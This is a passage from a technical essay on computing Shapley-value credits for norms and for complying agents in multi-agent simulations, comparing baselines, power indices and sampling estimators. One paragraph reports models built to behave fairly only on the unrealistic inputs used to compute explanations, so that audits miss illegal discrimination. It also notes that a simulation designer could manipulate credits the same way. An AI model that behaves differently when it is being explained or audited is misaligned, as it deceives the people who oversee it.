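Sundararajan and Najmi also object to how researchers appeal to uniqueness. The Shapley value is the only method with certain properties once every coalition has a score, but the properties don't determine the scores. Different ways of scoring produce very different credits, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a longer list of properties of the model itself, but the user still has to supply the baseline. Similarly, the four properties that Montes and Sierra discuss justify how the Shapley value divides a gain among norms, but they don't determine whether the gain should be 0.30, 0.12 or 0.10.

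Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. An applicant who has been refused a loan can get a diploma but cannot change their age. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives age no credit and divides all the credit among the features that the applicant can change. A city council could likewise use a baseline that keeps national laws as they are. Those laws would then get no credit, and the council would learn what its own norms contribute.

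Where no baseline is clearly best, they suggest drawing baselines at random from a distribution and averaging the credits. In the city example, giving equal weight to no rule and to the law in force would produce credits of 0.125 for the benefit and 0.085 for the housing guarantee. These averages are hard to interpret, so reporting the credits for each baseline separately seems better.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a method that accounts for cause and effect. It sets the features in a coalition by intervention and then lets the other features respond as they would in the real world. For norms, this would mean letting the rest of society, including its lawmakers, react to a repeal. A city that could no longer fine people for sleeping on benches might remove the benches or open more shelters. The Barcelona model includes some reactions by the agents but none by lawmakers.

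The debate continued for years, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) still compares the conditional method with its main rival. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a broader criticism, proving that a feature that matters to a prediction can get no credit while an irrelevant one gets some. The tax norm's zero credit for the combined value is an example of the first problem. The second problem, credit for an irrelevant feature, cannot affect a null norm, but it can affect a norm that the full set does not need. If two clauses are interchangeable, removing either one changes nothing, but each gets credit for what it adds when the other is absent.

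### Legal orders that nobody would enact

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between conditioning and intervening as a catch-22. Conditioning requires a model of how all the features are related, while intervening produces impossible cases. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone gives the model a combination that never occurs in its training data, and the credits then depend on how the model extrapolates.

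Coalitions of norms can be just as strange. In the Barcelona model, the prison norm applies to anyone who sleeps on the street or steals food and has no money. It applies even without the fine norm, so in 16 of the 64 coalitions people go to prison for being unable to pay a fine that does not exist, an arrangement no parliament would pass. The prison norm comes before the fine norm in half of all orders, so half the weight in its Shapley value would come from these coalitions. The 18.3% increase it produces as the only norm, by far the largest for any single norm, also occurs without the fine norm.

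The objection is weaker for norms than for features in one respect. No person can have a third feature that differs from the product of the first two, but a country could in theory imprison people without fining them first, and doing so would have definite effects. The designer, however, has little evidence of what those effects would be. Aguilera and colleagues adjusted their agents' behaviour in preliminary trials until it looked typical, which gives no assurance that the agents would behave realistically under laws that nobody has lived under.

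Someone could also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic cases used to calculate credits, so that the explanations look fair. The builder of a policy simulation could change how agents respond to absurd combinations of laws. This would alter the credits but not the predictions for any law under serious discussion, and outsiders could compare only those predictions with experience.

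One remedy is to leave out the absurd orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For norms, the fine would always have to be added before the prison sentence that replaces it. But this abandons symmetry and can change the credits a great deal. In the town example from the beginning, cameras make no sense without a speed limit, so only one order would remain. The limit would then get 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the cameras 0.6 instead of 0.3, because the cameras get all the credit for the joint effect when they have to come second. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior assumptions as a significant limitation.

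Another remedy is to strengthen all the norms together instead of switching them on one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss one such method, Integrated Gradients, which moves every feature gradually from its baseline to its actual value and adds up each feature's effect along the way. They note that with an all-black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients produces dimmer versions of the original picture, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones.

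Lambert's example shows the difference for norms. Let t be the strength of the tax and s that of the transfers, each from 0 to 1. The gap between neighbouring incomes is then 10 − 3t − 7s, the average income is 25 − 10.5t + 10.5s, and

equality = 1 − 1.25 × gap / average income

When both norms have the same strength a, a slight increase in the tax alone changes equality at a rate of −0.06 + 0.21a. Raising the tax therefore lowers equality until both norms reach about 29% of their full strength, and raises it from then on. As a rises from 0 to 1, the average effect is 0.045 for the tax and 0.455 for the transfers. The two credits again add up to 0.5, but the tax's credit is 0.045 instead of 0.001. A government could enact every system along the way because the tax always raises exactly enough to pay for the transfers, whereas Shapley's method uses a tax whose revenue disappears and transfers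 that nobody pays for.

This method suits norms with adjustable parameters, such as tax rates and fines. It is harder to apply to a norm such as eviction, which has no obvious half-strength version. In a simulation, the designer would also need to estimate the effects of many small changes, each of which could easily be smaller than the noise.

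## Social laws that some agents disobey

A law achieves nothing if nobody obeys it, so a designer may want to know which agents it depends on. *Power in Normative Systems*, by Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek, Moshe Tennenholtz and Michael Wooldridge, addressed this question in 2009, twelve years before Montes and Sierra's first paper on norms. It uses closely related mathematics, but the players are agents instead of norms, and they get credit for complying.

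The paper belongs to research on social laws, which Yoav Shoham and Tennenholtz began in 1992. A social law forbids certain actions so that agents don't get in each other's way. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, each trying to reach the other's corner. They might collide if they move freely, but not if a social law allows them to move only clockwise.

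Fernandez and colleagues assume that every agent obeys. So does *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025), which calls a law useful if the prohibited outcomes never occur when all agents obey it. In the grid, though, a single agent moving anticlockwise brings back the risk of a collision.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge had already argued in *Robust Normative Systems* (2008) that disobedience is inevitable in large systems. An agent may never receive the message announcing a law, may profit from ignoring it, or may be a computer virus. Penalties help only if the authority can detect violations and reach the offender, which is difficult across national borders.

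### A law for a shared printer

The model consists of states and transitions between them, and each transition belongs to the agent that causes it. A social law is a list of forbidden transitions. Every state must keep at least one allowed outgoing transition, so that the system never gets stuck. The designer writes the goal in a temporal logic, a language for claims such as "on every possible run, this eventually happens" or "on some run, this never happens".

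To test a coalition of agents, the designer deletes its members' forbidden transitions, keeps everyone else's, and checks whether the goal holds in the resulting system. If it does, the coalition succeeds, because its members' compliance is enough to secure the goal.

In the main example of the 2008 paper, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They take turns, and fixed background rules stop them from taking things they don't need. The social law requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release all of its resources on its next turn. The goal is that, whatever happens, each agent repeatedly holds everything it needs at once.

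Both a and b have to comply, because either could keep the only printer forever. At least one of c and d must also comply so that one scanner stays in circulation, since if both disobeyed, they could each keep a scanner and leave b without one. The successful coalitions are therefore {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and all four agents.

Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a law as the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating the goal. Here the resilience is zero, because a can defeat the goal by disobeying alone. Resilience is a single number for the whole law, so it doesn't show that c and d matter much less than a and b.

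### Two measures of power

The 2009 paper measures each agent's importance with power indices, which researchers originally developed to study voting. An agent is pivotal for a coalition if the coalition fails without it and succeeds once it joins. The Banzhaf score is the number of coalitions for which an agent is pivotal. Dividing it by the number of coalitions that the agent could join gives the Banzhaf measure:

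Banzhaf measure of agent i = Banzhaf score of i / 2^(n − 1)

The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of a game in which a successful coalition is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. An agent's index is the share of all orders of arrival in which its arrival makes the coalition successful. The 2008 paper doesn't calculate these indices, but they are easy to work out for its example.

| Agent | Coalitions for which it is pivotal | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index |
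|---|---|---|---|
| a | {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, c, d} | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| b | {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| c | {a, b} | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| d | {a, b} | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The Banzhaf measures add up to 1 here, but in general they don't. The Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1 if the goal holds when everyone obeys and fails when nobody does. According to *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018), the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and a "transfer" axiom. The transfer axiom replaces additivity, which doesn't suit games scored 0 or 1 because the sum of two such games can be 2.

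The two measures assume different probabilities of compliance. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that an agent is pivotal if each of the others tosses a fair coin to decide whether to obey. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that the others all obey with the same probability, and averages the agent's chance of being pivotal over every value of that probability from 0 to 1. A designer who knows the actual compliance rate could use it instead. If each of the other agents obeys 90% of the time, a is pivotal with probability 0.89 and c with probability 0.08, a much bigger gap than either index gives.

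The 2009 paper suggests that designers will usually want to spread power evenly, to avoid bottlenecks and single points of failure. Equal indices don't guarantee this, so a designer should also check resilience. The two agents in the grid have an index of 1/2 each, yet either can cause a collision. If the four office agents needed only a PC each, any two of them could secure the goal. Their indices would also be equal, at 1/4 each, but the law would still work if two agents disobeyed.

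Obedience can also prevent a law's goal from being met. Some goals require only that something remain possible, and every agent that obeys removes some possibilities. In an admittedly odd example, Ågotnes and colleagues take the goal that it remain possible for b never to get what it needs. The goal holds if only b complies, but fails if a, b and c do. The Shapley value of compliance is −2/3 for a, −1/6 each for c and d, and 0 for b. A law with such a goal is like a norm set that isn't monotone.

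### Why counting is hard

The 2009 paper proves that computing the Banzhaf score is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where any one proposed solution can be checked quickly. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. In this model, checking whether an agent is pivotal for one coalition is quick, but the number of coalitions doubles with every agent added. A fast method for counting the coalitions for which an agent is pivotal could also be used to count the solutions of any logical puzzle, and so show whether it has any. This would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

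Computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-equivalent, meaning that a fast method for computing it would give a fast method for the counting problems in #P, and vice versa. The problem is not itself in #P because the index is a fraction rather than a count.

A construction from the 2008 paper helps explain the difficulty. It turns any logical formula into a system with one agent for each variable, where a variable counts as true if its agent disobeys. Each coalition then corresponds to one way of setting the variables. The goal is that the formula is true and that one additional agent complies. This additional agent is pivotal for exactly those coalitions that make the formula true, so its Banzhaf score is the number of solutions to the formula.

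If a goal must hold on every possible run, extra obedience can never break it, so Ågotnes and colleagues can quickly test whether a coalition's compliance is enough whatever the other agents do. For other goals, the designer may also have to examine every larger coalition. The indices remain hard to compute even for goals that obedience never breaks, because counting the solutions of formulas without negation is already #P-complete.

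The 2009 paper also investigates some easy cases. Two shortcuts follow from the definitions, whatever the goal. An agent that the law doesn't restrict has no power, so if a law restricts five agents out of a thousand, only the 32 coalitions of those five need checking. If success depends only on how many agents comply, each of the n agents has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n. A designer who can accept estimates can also sample coalitions.

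The designer's assumptions about agents outside the coalition can matter just as much. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to divide responsibility for a software failure among the program's states. A coalition of states succeeds if different choices in those states could have prevented the failure. If choices in the states that the failed run never visited are assumed to work against the coalition, computing the values is #P-complete. If they are assumed to help it, the computation takes only polynomial time for simple goals such as reaching a target state. In that case, a state is responsible only if changing the choice made there would have been enough on its own to prevent the failure, so m responsible states get 1/m each.

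### Blame for a crash

Shapley values can also divide blame among agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they crash if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide between the two cars.

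Mu and Najib define a coalition's worth as the probability of a crash when its members act as they did and the other cars do their best to prevent one. The first car gets 0.64 of the blame and the second 0.24. The first gets more because its brakes were more likely to work.

A social law that requires both cars to brake gives the same numbers, assuming that a disobedient car doesn't brake.

| Cars that obey | Probability of avoiding a crash |
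|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 0.80 |
| Second only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.88 |

The first car adds 0.80 if it obeys first and 0.48 if it obeys second, an average of 0.64. The second car adds 0.40 or 0.08, an average of 0.24. The Shapley value is the same whether agents start obeying one by one or stop obeying one by one, so the blame for breaking a law equals the credit for keeping it, provided that both calculations use the same two courses of action for each agent.

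### Credit for norms and credit for agents

Montes and Sierra's method would treat the braking law as a single norm and give it the whole 0.88, without showing that most of this depends on the first car. Dividing the 0.88 between the cars would show this, but it would not help a designer choose among several norms.

The two approaches also score success differently. Montes and Sierra average a graded score over many runs, while in the 2009 paper the goal either holds or fails. When a goal must hold on every run, a single possible failure defeats it, however unlikely. An agent may therefore have a lot of power over a law because of something it would almost never do.

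The office example can show both kinds of credit if the law is split into three norms that require agents to release the printer, the scanners and the PCs respectively. If everyone obeys the norms in force, achieving the goal requires both the printer norm and the scanner norm, so each gets a credit of 1/2. The PC norm gets nothing because there are more PCs than agents who need one.

One can also treat each agent's obedience to each norm as a separate player. The goal then requires a and b to release the printer, and at least two of b, c and d to release their scanners.

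| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the printer | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.70 |
| Release the scanner | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Release the PC | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Agent b now gets more credit than a because it has to share two kinds of equipment. The separate calculations gave a and b 0.42 each and the two useful norms 0.50 each. The totals here differ because splitting players changes their Shapley values. Owen's method of grouping players would restore either the agents' totals or the norms' totals, but a single grouping cannot restore both.

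The combined table is most useful when an agent disobeys. Suppose b ignores the whole law and keeps the printer. The goal then fails under every combination of norms, so all three norms get zero credit. A designer who saw only those credits might abolish the printer norm as useless, although it would work if b obeyed it. The designer needs either to get b to comply or to buy a second printer. If d ignored the law instead, the goal would still hold, and the norms would get the same credits as when every agent obeys.

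The credits in the tax society also depend on who obeys. If its ten evaders paid like everyone else, the authority would have nobody to catch or fine, and the detection and fine norms would be null for equality. Montes and Sierra expect the best norm set to depend on how agents decide whether to obey, and on how many agents decide in each way. The credits must depend on this too, so a designer who measures them in a society of mostly honest agents cannot assume they will be the same in a less honest one.

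## The cost of crediting twenty norms

The tax society has four norms and the Barcelona model has six, few enough to simulate every coalition. Real tax codes and platform rulebooks have many more, and each extra norm doubles the number of coalitions. The table assumes 500 runs per coalition, as in the tax society.

| Norms | Coalitions | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 32,000 |
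| 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 537 billion |

If a run takes a millisecond, twenty norms need six days of computing. If it takes a second, they need more than 16 years.

### Why an exact answer needs every coalition

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, write the Shapley value as a weighted sum of the scores of all coalitions. For n norms, the weight of coalition S in norm i's credit is

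1 / (n × C(n − 1, |S| − 1)) if S contains i

−1 / (n × C(n − 1, |S|)) if it does not

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. None of these weights is zero. Suppose a designer calculates a credit without scoring some coalition S. Two societies could have the same scores everywhere else and different scores for S. The designer would report the same credit for both, although the true credits differ, so at least one report would be wrong. When simulation is the only way to learn alignment, an exact method therefore has to score every coalition.

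This argument counts scores rather than computing steps, so it does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or any other assumption about which problems are hard for computers. It would hold even if P = NP, because the designer lacks information, not computing power. The #P-completeness result for social laws differs because the designer there has a full description of the system.

Most individual coalitions have little effect on a norm's credit, though. With twenty norms, the weights range from 1/20 for the empty and full coalitions to 1/1,847,560 for coalitions of ten. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the largest possible error in the score of one coalition of ten would change a credit by about a millionth.

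The designer can therefore save runs even while scoring every coalition. Only 422 of the coalitions contain at most two norms or lack at most two. Giving each of these 500 runs and every other coalition one run takes about 1.26 million runs instead of 524 million. By the calculation used for noise in the four-norm study, the upper bound on a credit's standard error rises only from 0.005 to 0.008. This approach is impractical for thirty norms, because even one run per coalition would take about a billion runs.

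### Sampling orders

For larger norm sets, the designer has to skip most coalitions. Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed a way to do this in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Their method, permutation sampling, uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Draw m orders of the norms at random, with replacement.
2. For each order, start at the baseline and add the norms one at a time. Score the coalition at every stage and record how much each norm adds.
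3. Average each norm's m recorded contributions.

Adding twenty norms one at a time forms 21 coalitions, including the empty one, and gives a contribution for each norm. *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* describes the estimate, a norm's average contribution over m sampled orders, as unbiased and consistent. It is unbiased because every order is equally likely to be drawn, so a norm's expected contribution in a random order is its Shapley value. It is consistent because the average converges to that value as m grows.

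How many orders are enough? Scores lie between −1 and +1, so a marginal contribution lies between −2 and 2. Let X be the difference between one recorded contribution and the norm's true credit. X has an average of zero and a range of width 4, and a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma then gives, for any positive t,

E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(2t²)

The m orders are independent, so the corresponding bound for the sum of m such differences is exp(2mt²). By Markov's inequality, the probability that this sum reaches mε is at most exp(2mt² − tmε). The bound is tightest at t = ε/4, where it equals exp(−mε²/8). Doubling it to cover errors in both directions gives

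P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−mε²/8)

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, m must be at least 8 × ln(40) / 0.05², or about 11,800 orders. This minimum does not depend on the number of norms, which affects only the number of coalitions in each order.

A guarantee for all twenty norms at once requires more orders. If each norm has at most a 0.25% chance of a large error, the chance that any of the twenty has one is at most 5%, even though the norms share the same orders. Replacing ln(40) with ln(800) raises the requirement to about 21,400 orders.

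| Largest error | Norms covered by the 95% guarantee | Orders | Coalition scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | One | 11,805 | 247,905 |
| 0.05 | All twenty | 21,391 | 449,211 |
| 0.01 | One | 295,111 | 6,197,331 |
| 0.01 | All twenty | 534,769 | 11,230,149 |

The smaller error may well be necessary. The twenty credits sum to a gain of at most 2, so they average at most 0.1, and an error of 0.05 could easily put two norms in the wrong order.

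The bound allows for the worst case, in which contributions swing between −2 and 2. If their standard deviation is only 0.5, the usual normal approximation gives (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 385 orders (about 8,100 scores), to estimate one norm's credit to within 0.05. A designer can estimate the standard deviation from the first few hundred orders and then decide how many more to draw.

All these errors are absolute. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) instead estimates Shapley values to within a factor of 1 + ε from a polynomial number of orders, when contributions are never negative. No such guarantee is possible for norms in general. If every coalition scores zero, except perhaps one, the credits are either zero or tiny. Keeping the relative error small would require distinguishing these cases, which again means scoring every coalition.

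### One run per coalition

The designer does not need 500 runs for each score. Alignment is the expected score of a run's final state, so a single run gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of it. The difference between two runs' scores is then an unbiased estimate of a marginal contribution, and it also lies between −2 and 2, so the error bound still holds. With one fresh run for each coalition in those orders, estimating one norm's credit to within 0.05 takes about 248,000 runs, compared with 124 million at 500 runs per coalition.

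More runs per coalition would make each contribution more precise, but the designer does better to spend them on new orders. Let V be the variance of a norm's true contributions across orders and W the extra variance from simulating with single runs. With r runs per coalition and m orders, the variance of the estimated credit is

(V + W/r) / m

For a total of B runs, m = B / (21r), so the variance equals 21 × (rV + W) / B. This is lowest when r = 1.

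The 21 runs within an order can all start from the same random society, which reduces the noise. The estimate stays unbiased because the expected difference between two runs is the same whether or not they are independent.

*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) examines a related way to save effort, drawing a pool of samples once and reusing it. The pooled estimates converged much as fresh ones did, but pooling was not always better. For norms, the best candidates for a pool are the empty and full coalitions, because they appear in every order. Simulating each of them 500 times in advance saves about 22,600 of the 248,000 runs. Sampling more orders cannot average out an error in the stored scores, but only 1/20 of any such error enters a norm's credit.

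Single runs do not work for every target. Montes and Sierra also measure how compatible several values are under a norm set, by taking the lowest of its alignments with them. They point out that averaging and taking a minimum cannot in general be swapped. Suppose half of all runs end with equality at 1 and fairness at 0, and the other half end the opposite way. Both alignments are 0.5, so compatibility is 0.5. But the lower score in every run is 0, so these scores average 0. A designer who credits norms using the lowest score from each run therefore gets the wrong answer, however many orders are sampled.

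Averaging several runs before taking the minimum reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In this example, the estimate is still about 0.018 too low after 500 runs. The bias is worst when two alignments are close, and a search for the highest compatibility tends to make them equal. The norm set that Montes and Sierra found this way has an alignment of 0.74 with both equality and fairness. Their combined value doesn't have this bias, because they multiply the two scores within each final state before averaging over runs.

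### Stratified sampling

In the town with a speed limit and cameras, the cameras add 0 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second. A random sample of 100 orders usually won't contain exactly 50 of each, so the estimated credit has a standard error of 0.03. Scoring one order of each kind and averaging the cameras' two contributions gives the correct credit of 0.3.

Stratified sampling applies this idea to larger sets. The designer estimates a norm's average contribution at each position in the order, then averages the estimates with equal weight. This removes the variance due to differences between positions, but not the variance due to which norms arrived earlier.

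Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, also take more samples where contributions vary more. A fine, for instance, contributes nothing when it is added first, so most of its runs should go to later positions. The paper reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. The designer needs a pilot sample to find where contributions vary most, and a small pilot can miss a rare but large interaction.

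### Using each coalition for every norm

Permutation sampling uses most coalitions' scores to estimate the credit of only two norms, the one that just joined the coalition and the one that joins next. But every coalition's score has a non-zero weight in every norm's credit. A method called maximum sample reuse therefore draws coalitions directly. It adds a multiple of each score to the estimates for the norms in the coalition and subtracts a multiple from the estimates for the others.

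However, the estimates then depend on the scores themselves, not on the differences between them. Suppose every coalition scores about 0.9, so no norm makes much difference. If the designer samples all coalition sizes equally often, a single coalition of ten norms out of twenty adds about 1.71 to each member's estimate and subtracts the same amount from each of the others. These amounts cancel only after many samples.

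Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, solve this by first fitting a simpler function f to the sampled scores. They choose a type of function whose Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly, such as a linear function or a collection of decision trees. Since Shapley values are additive,

credit for A = credit for f + credit for (A − f)

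The designer calculates the first term exactly and uses sample reuse only for the second. If f fits well, the leftover scores are small and so is the noise. To avoid bias, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts, fit f to nine of them, and use the tenth to correct it. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

Simulation noise remains even if f matches alignment perfectly. Suppose single-run scores have the largest possible standard deviation, 1, and the designer again samples all coalition sizes equally often. Estimating one credit to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 10,400 runs. Permutation sampling with independent runs would need about 64,500 to average out the same noise, even if a norm's true contribution were the same in every order. An imperfect f would raise the 10,400 figure, but reusing runs clearly suits noisy scores.

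### Credits as a regression

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. The designer looks for one number x(i) per norm such that the numbers of a coalition's members add up, as nearly as possible, to the coalition's gain over the baseline. The best numbers minimise

the sum, over all coalitions S except the empty and full ones, of w(S) × [A(S) − A(∅) − the sum of x(i) over the members of S]²

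where w(S) = 1 / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)), and the numbers for all the norms must add up exactly to the full gain. In the town, the limit's number should be close to 0.1 and the cameras' number close to 0, but they must total 0.7. The best compromise raises both by 0.3, which gives the familiar 0.4 and 0.3.

KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), a standard tool for explaining machine-learning predictions, solves this regression for a sample of coalitions. It draws each coalition with probability proportional to w(S). Musco and Witter call this choice heuristic in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024). With twenty norms, about 30% of the draws would go to the 40 coalitions that contain only one norm or all but one.

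Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws every coalition size equally often, so those 40 coalitions get about 11% of the draws. They derive this rule from leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of a regression matters. They prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n is enough for a solution that fits almost as well as the true Shapley values. The estimates are closer to the true values when a plain sum describes the scores better. If the norms do not interact, the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

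In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the best available version of KernelSHAP. Musco and Witter also tested the methods with noisy scores, which is closer to the situation with norms. Leverage SHAP did at least as well as the other methods when the noise was low or moderate.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Both methods work much better when the designer scores each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other norms. Musco and Witter found that this reduces the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. For any norm, a coalition and its complement have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so anything their scores have in common cancels:

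φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of weight(S) × [A(S) − A(complement of S)]

For the speed limit, the two differences are 0.1 − 0 and 0.7 − 0. Each has a weight of 1/2, which gives 0.4.

Fumagalli and colleagues built a method called OddSHAP on this result. It uses decision trees to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression that includes them but leaves out the terms that cancel. The table uses their results for four of their eight games, at about 100 evaluations per player. The players in these games are parts of an input to a machine-learning model. I rescaled the figures so that permutation sampling's squared error is 1 in each game.

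| Method | Film reviews, 14 players | Real estate, 15 | Images, 16 | Cancer, 30 | Average rank among 11 methods, all eight games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample reuse | 1.2 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 200 | 7.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Reuse with fitted trees | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 2.7 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.50 |

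The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so a figure of 0.07 means that permutation sampling would need about 14 times as many evaluations to do as well. The fitted trees do badly on the cancer data, but Witter and colleagues found them better than the older methods on average across their own eight datasets. At 40 evaluations per player, the trees' squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. KernelSHAP did better than the trees with very small samples.

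### Choosing the next coalition

All these methods fix their sampling rule in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) introduced an adaptive method for games in which each evaluation takes a lot of computation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every coalition's score and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The designer then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values, updates the model and repeats.

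The calculations between evaluations are slow, and a run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. ShapleyOG, a method by Rundel and colleagues, makes these calculations between 233 and 1,634 times faster, mainly by updating the model's settings less often and by working with complementary pairs. It is about as accurate as the original method.

In a comparison with six non-adaptive methods on 15 games, using between 256 and 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG had an average rank between 1.3 and 1.5 at every number of evaluations tested, while OddSHAP's was between 2.0 and 2.6. In some cases ShapleyOG needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. On the games closest in size to a set of twenty norms, its average ranks were 1.0 to 1.3 for a game with 19 players and 1.4 to 2.2 for one with 20.

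Whether ShapleyOG is worthwhile depends on how long a simulation takes. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time when each takes a tenth of a second or more. A toy tax system probably runs too fast to benefit from ShapleyOG, but a detailed model of a city could easily be slow enough.

### Exact credits from structure

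An exact answer requires every coalition's score when the designer knows nothing about how the scores are related. With some knowledge of their structure, the designer may be able to compute exact credits quickly. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (2022) notes that some classes of games have fast exact methods, while for others computing the Shapley value is NP-hard.

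Norms may fall into groups that do not affect each other. If twenty norms form five such groups of four, the designer can calculate the credits in each group with all the other norms at baseline. This requires scoring 15 non-empty coalitions per group plus the empty one that all groups share, or 76 in total. At 500 runs per coalition, that is 38,000 runs. The designer can also score the full set to check the grouping, because the groups' gains should add up to the full set's gain if the groups do not affect each other.

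Another useful case is a norm set in which norms interact only in pairs. Each norm's credit is then its effect on its own plus half of its joint dividend with every other norm. Its removal loss contains the whole of those dividends, so

φ(i) = ½ × (effect of i alone + removal loss of i)

For twenty norms, this requires 42 coalitions: the empty one, the full set, each norm alone and each set missing only one norm. At 500 runs per coalition, the total is 21,000 runs.

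The three American benefits interact almost entirely in pairs, so they provide a test of the formula. The Child Tax Credit alone moves 5,241,000 children out of poverty, and removing it from the three lowers their total by 4,480,000. The average of these two figures is 4,860,500, which is within about 500 of the credit's Shapley value. The formula is equally accurate for the stimulus cheques and unemployment insurance.

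The formula fails badly for the tax society, where benefits depend on all four norms. In the reconstruction of the combined value, the tax norm alone lowers the score by 0.29, and removing it from the full set lowers the score by 0.88. The formula credits it with about 0.30 instead of zero. A designer would notice the error because the four estimates add up to 2.05, while the gain is only 0.88. A correct total would be weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since errors from different interactions can cancel.

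Larger interactions require more scores. If no more than four norms ever interact, a set of twenty has up to 6,195 dividends to find. Pairing complementary coalitions helps here too, because many of these unknowns cancel, leaving 1,160. The designer can then find exact credits from 1,160 suitably chosen pairs, or 2,320 scores in all. The credits are exact only for the scores supplied, so they still carry any noise from the simulations.

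Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method that assumes no interactions among five or more players. Its squared error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the cancer data, which they modelled with decision trees. The error was about 35 times OddSHAP's on the film reviews, which they analysed with a neural network, because larger interactions mattered there. A designer should therefore have a reason to rule out large interactions before relying on such a method. It is poorly suited, for example, to rules that all depend on the same enforcement agency.

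### Untested on norms

Montes and Sierra left larger models to future work. The experiments that support the newer estimators use games from machine learning, not norm sets. The estimators may rank differently on norm sets, because a trained model usually gives the same prediction every time, while a simulated society gives a noisy score. An estimator that does best by fitting exact scores closely could lose much of its advantage when the scores are noisy.

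The tax society would make a good first test of the estimators. With its five tax rates counted separately, it has 256 coalitions, and scoring each with the usual 500 runs would take 128,000 runs and provide reference credits. Researchers could then give each estimator a few thousand single runs and see how close its credits come to the reference credits.

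## Rule sets that contradict themselves

Montes and Sierra describe the norms in a norm set as compatible "by construction", because each one controls a different aspect of how the society changes. For example, a tax rate cannot contradict a fine. In a rulebook that many people have written over many years, the rules may conflict. If one rule requires what another forbids, the designer cannot score the two together in a simulation without first deciding which one the agents follow.

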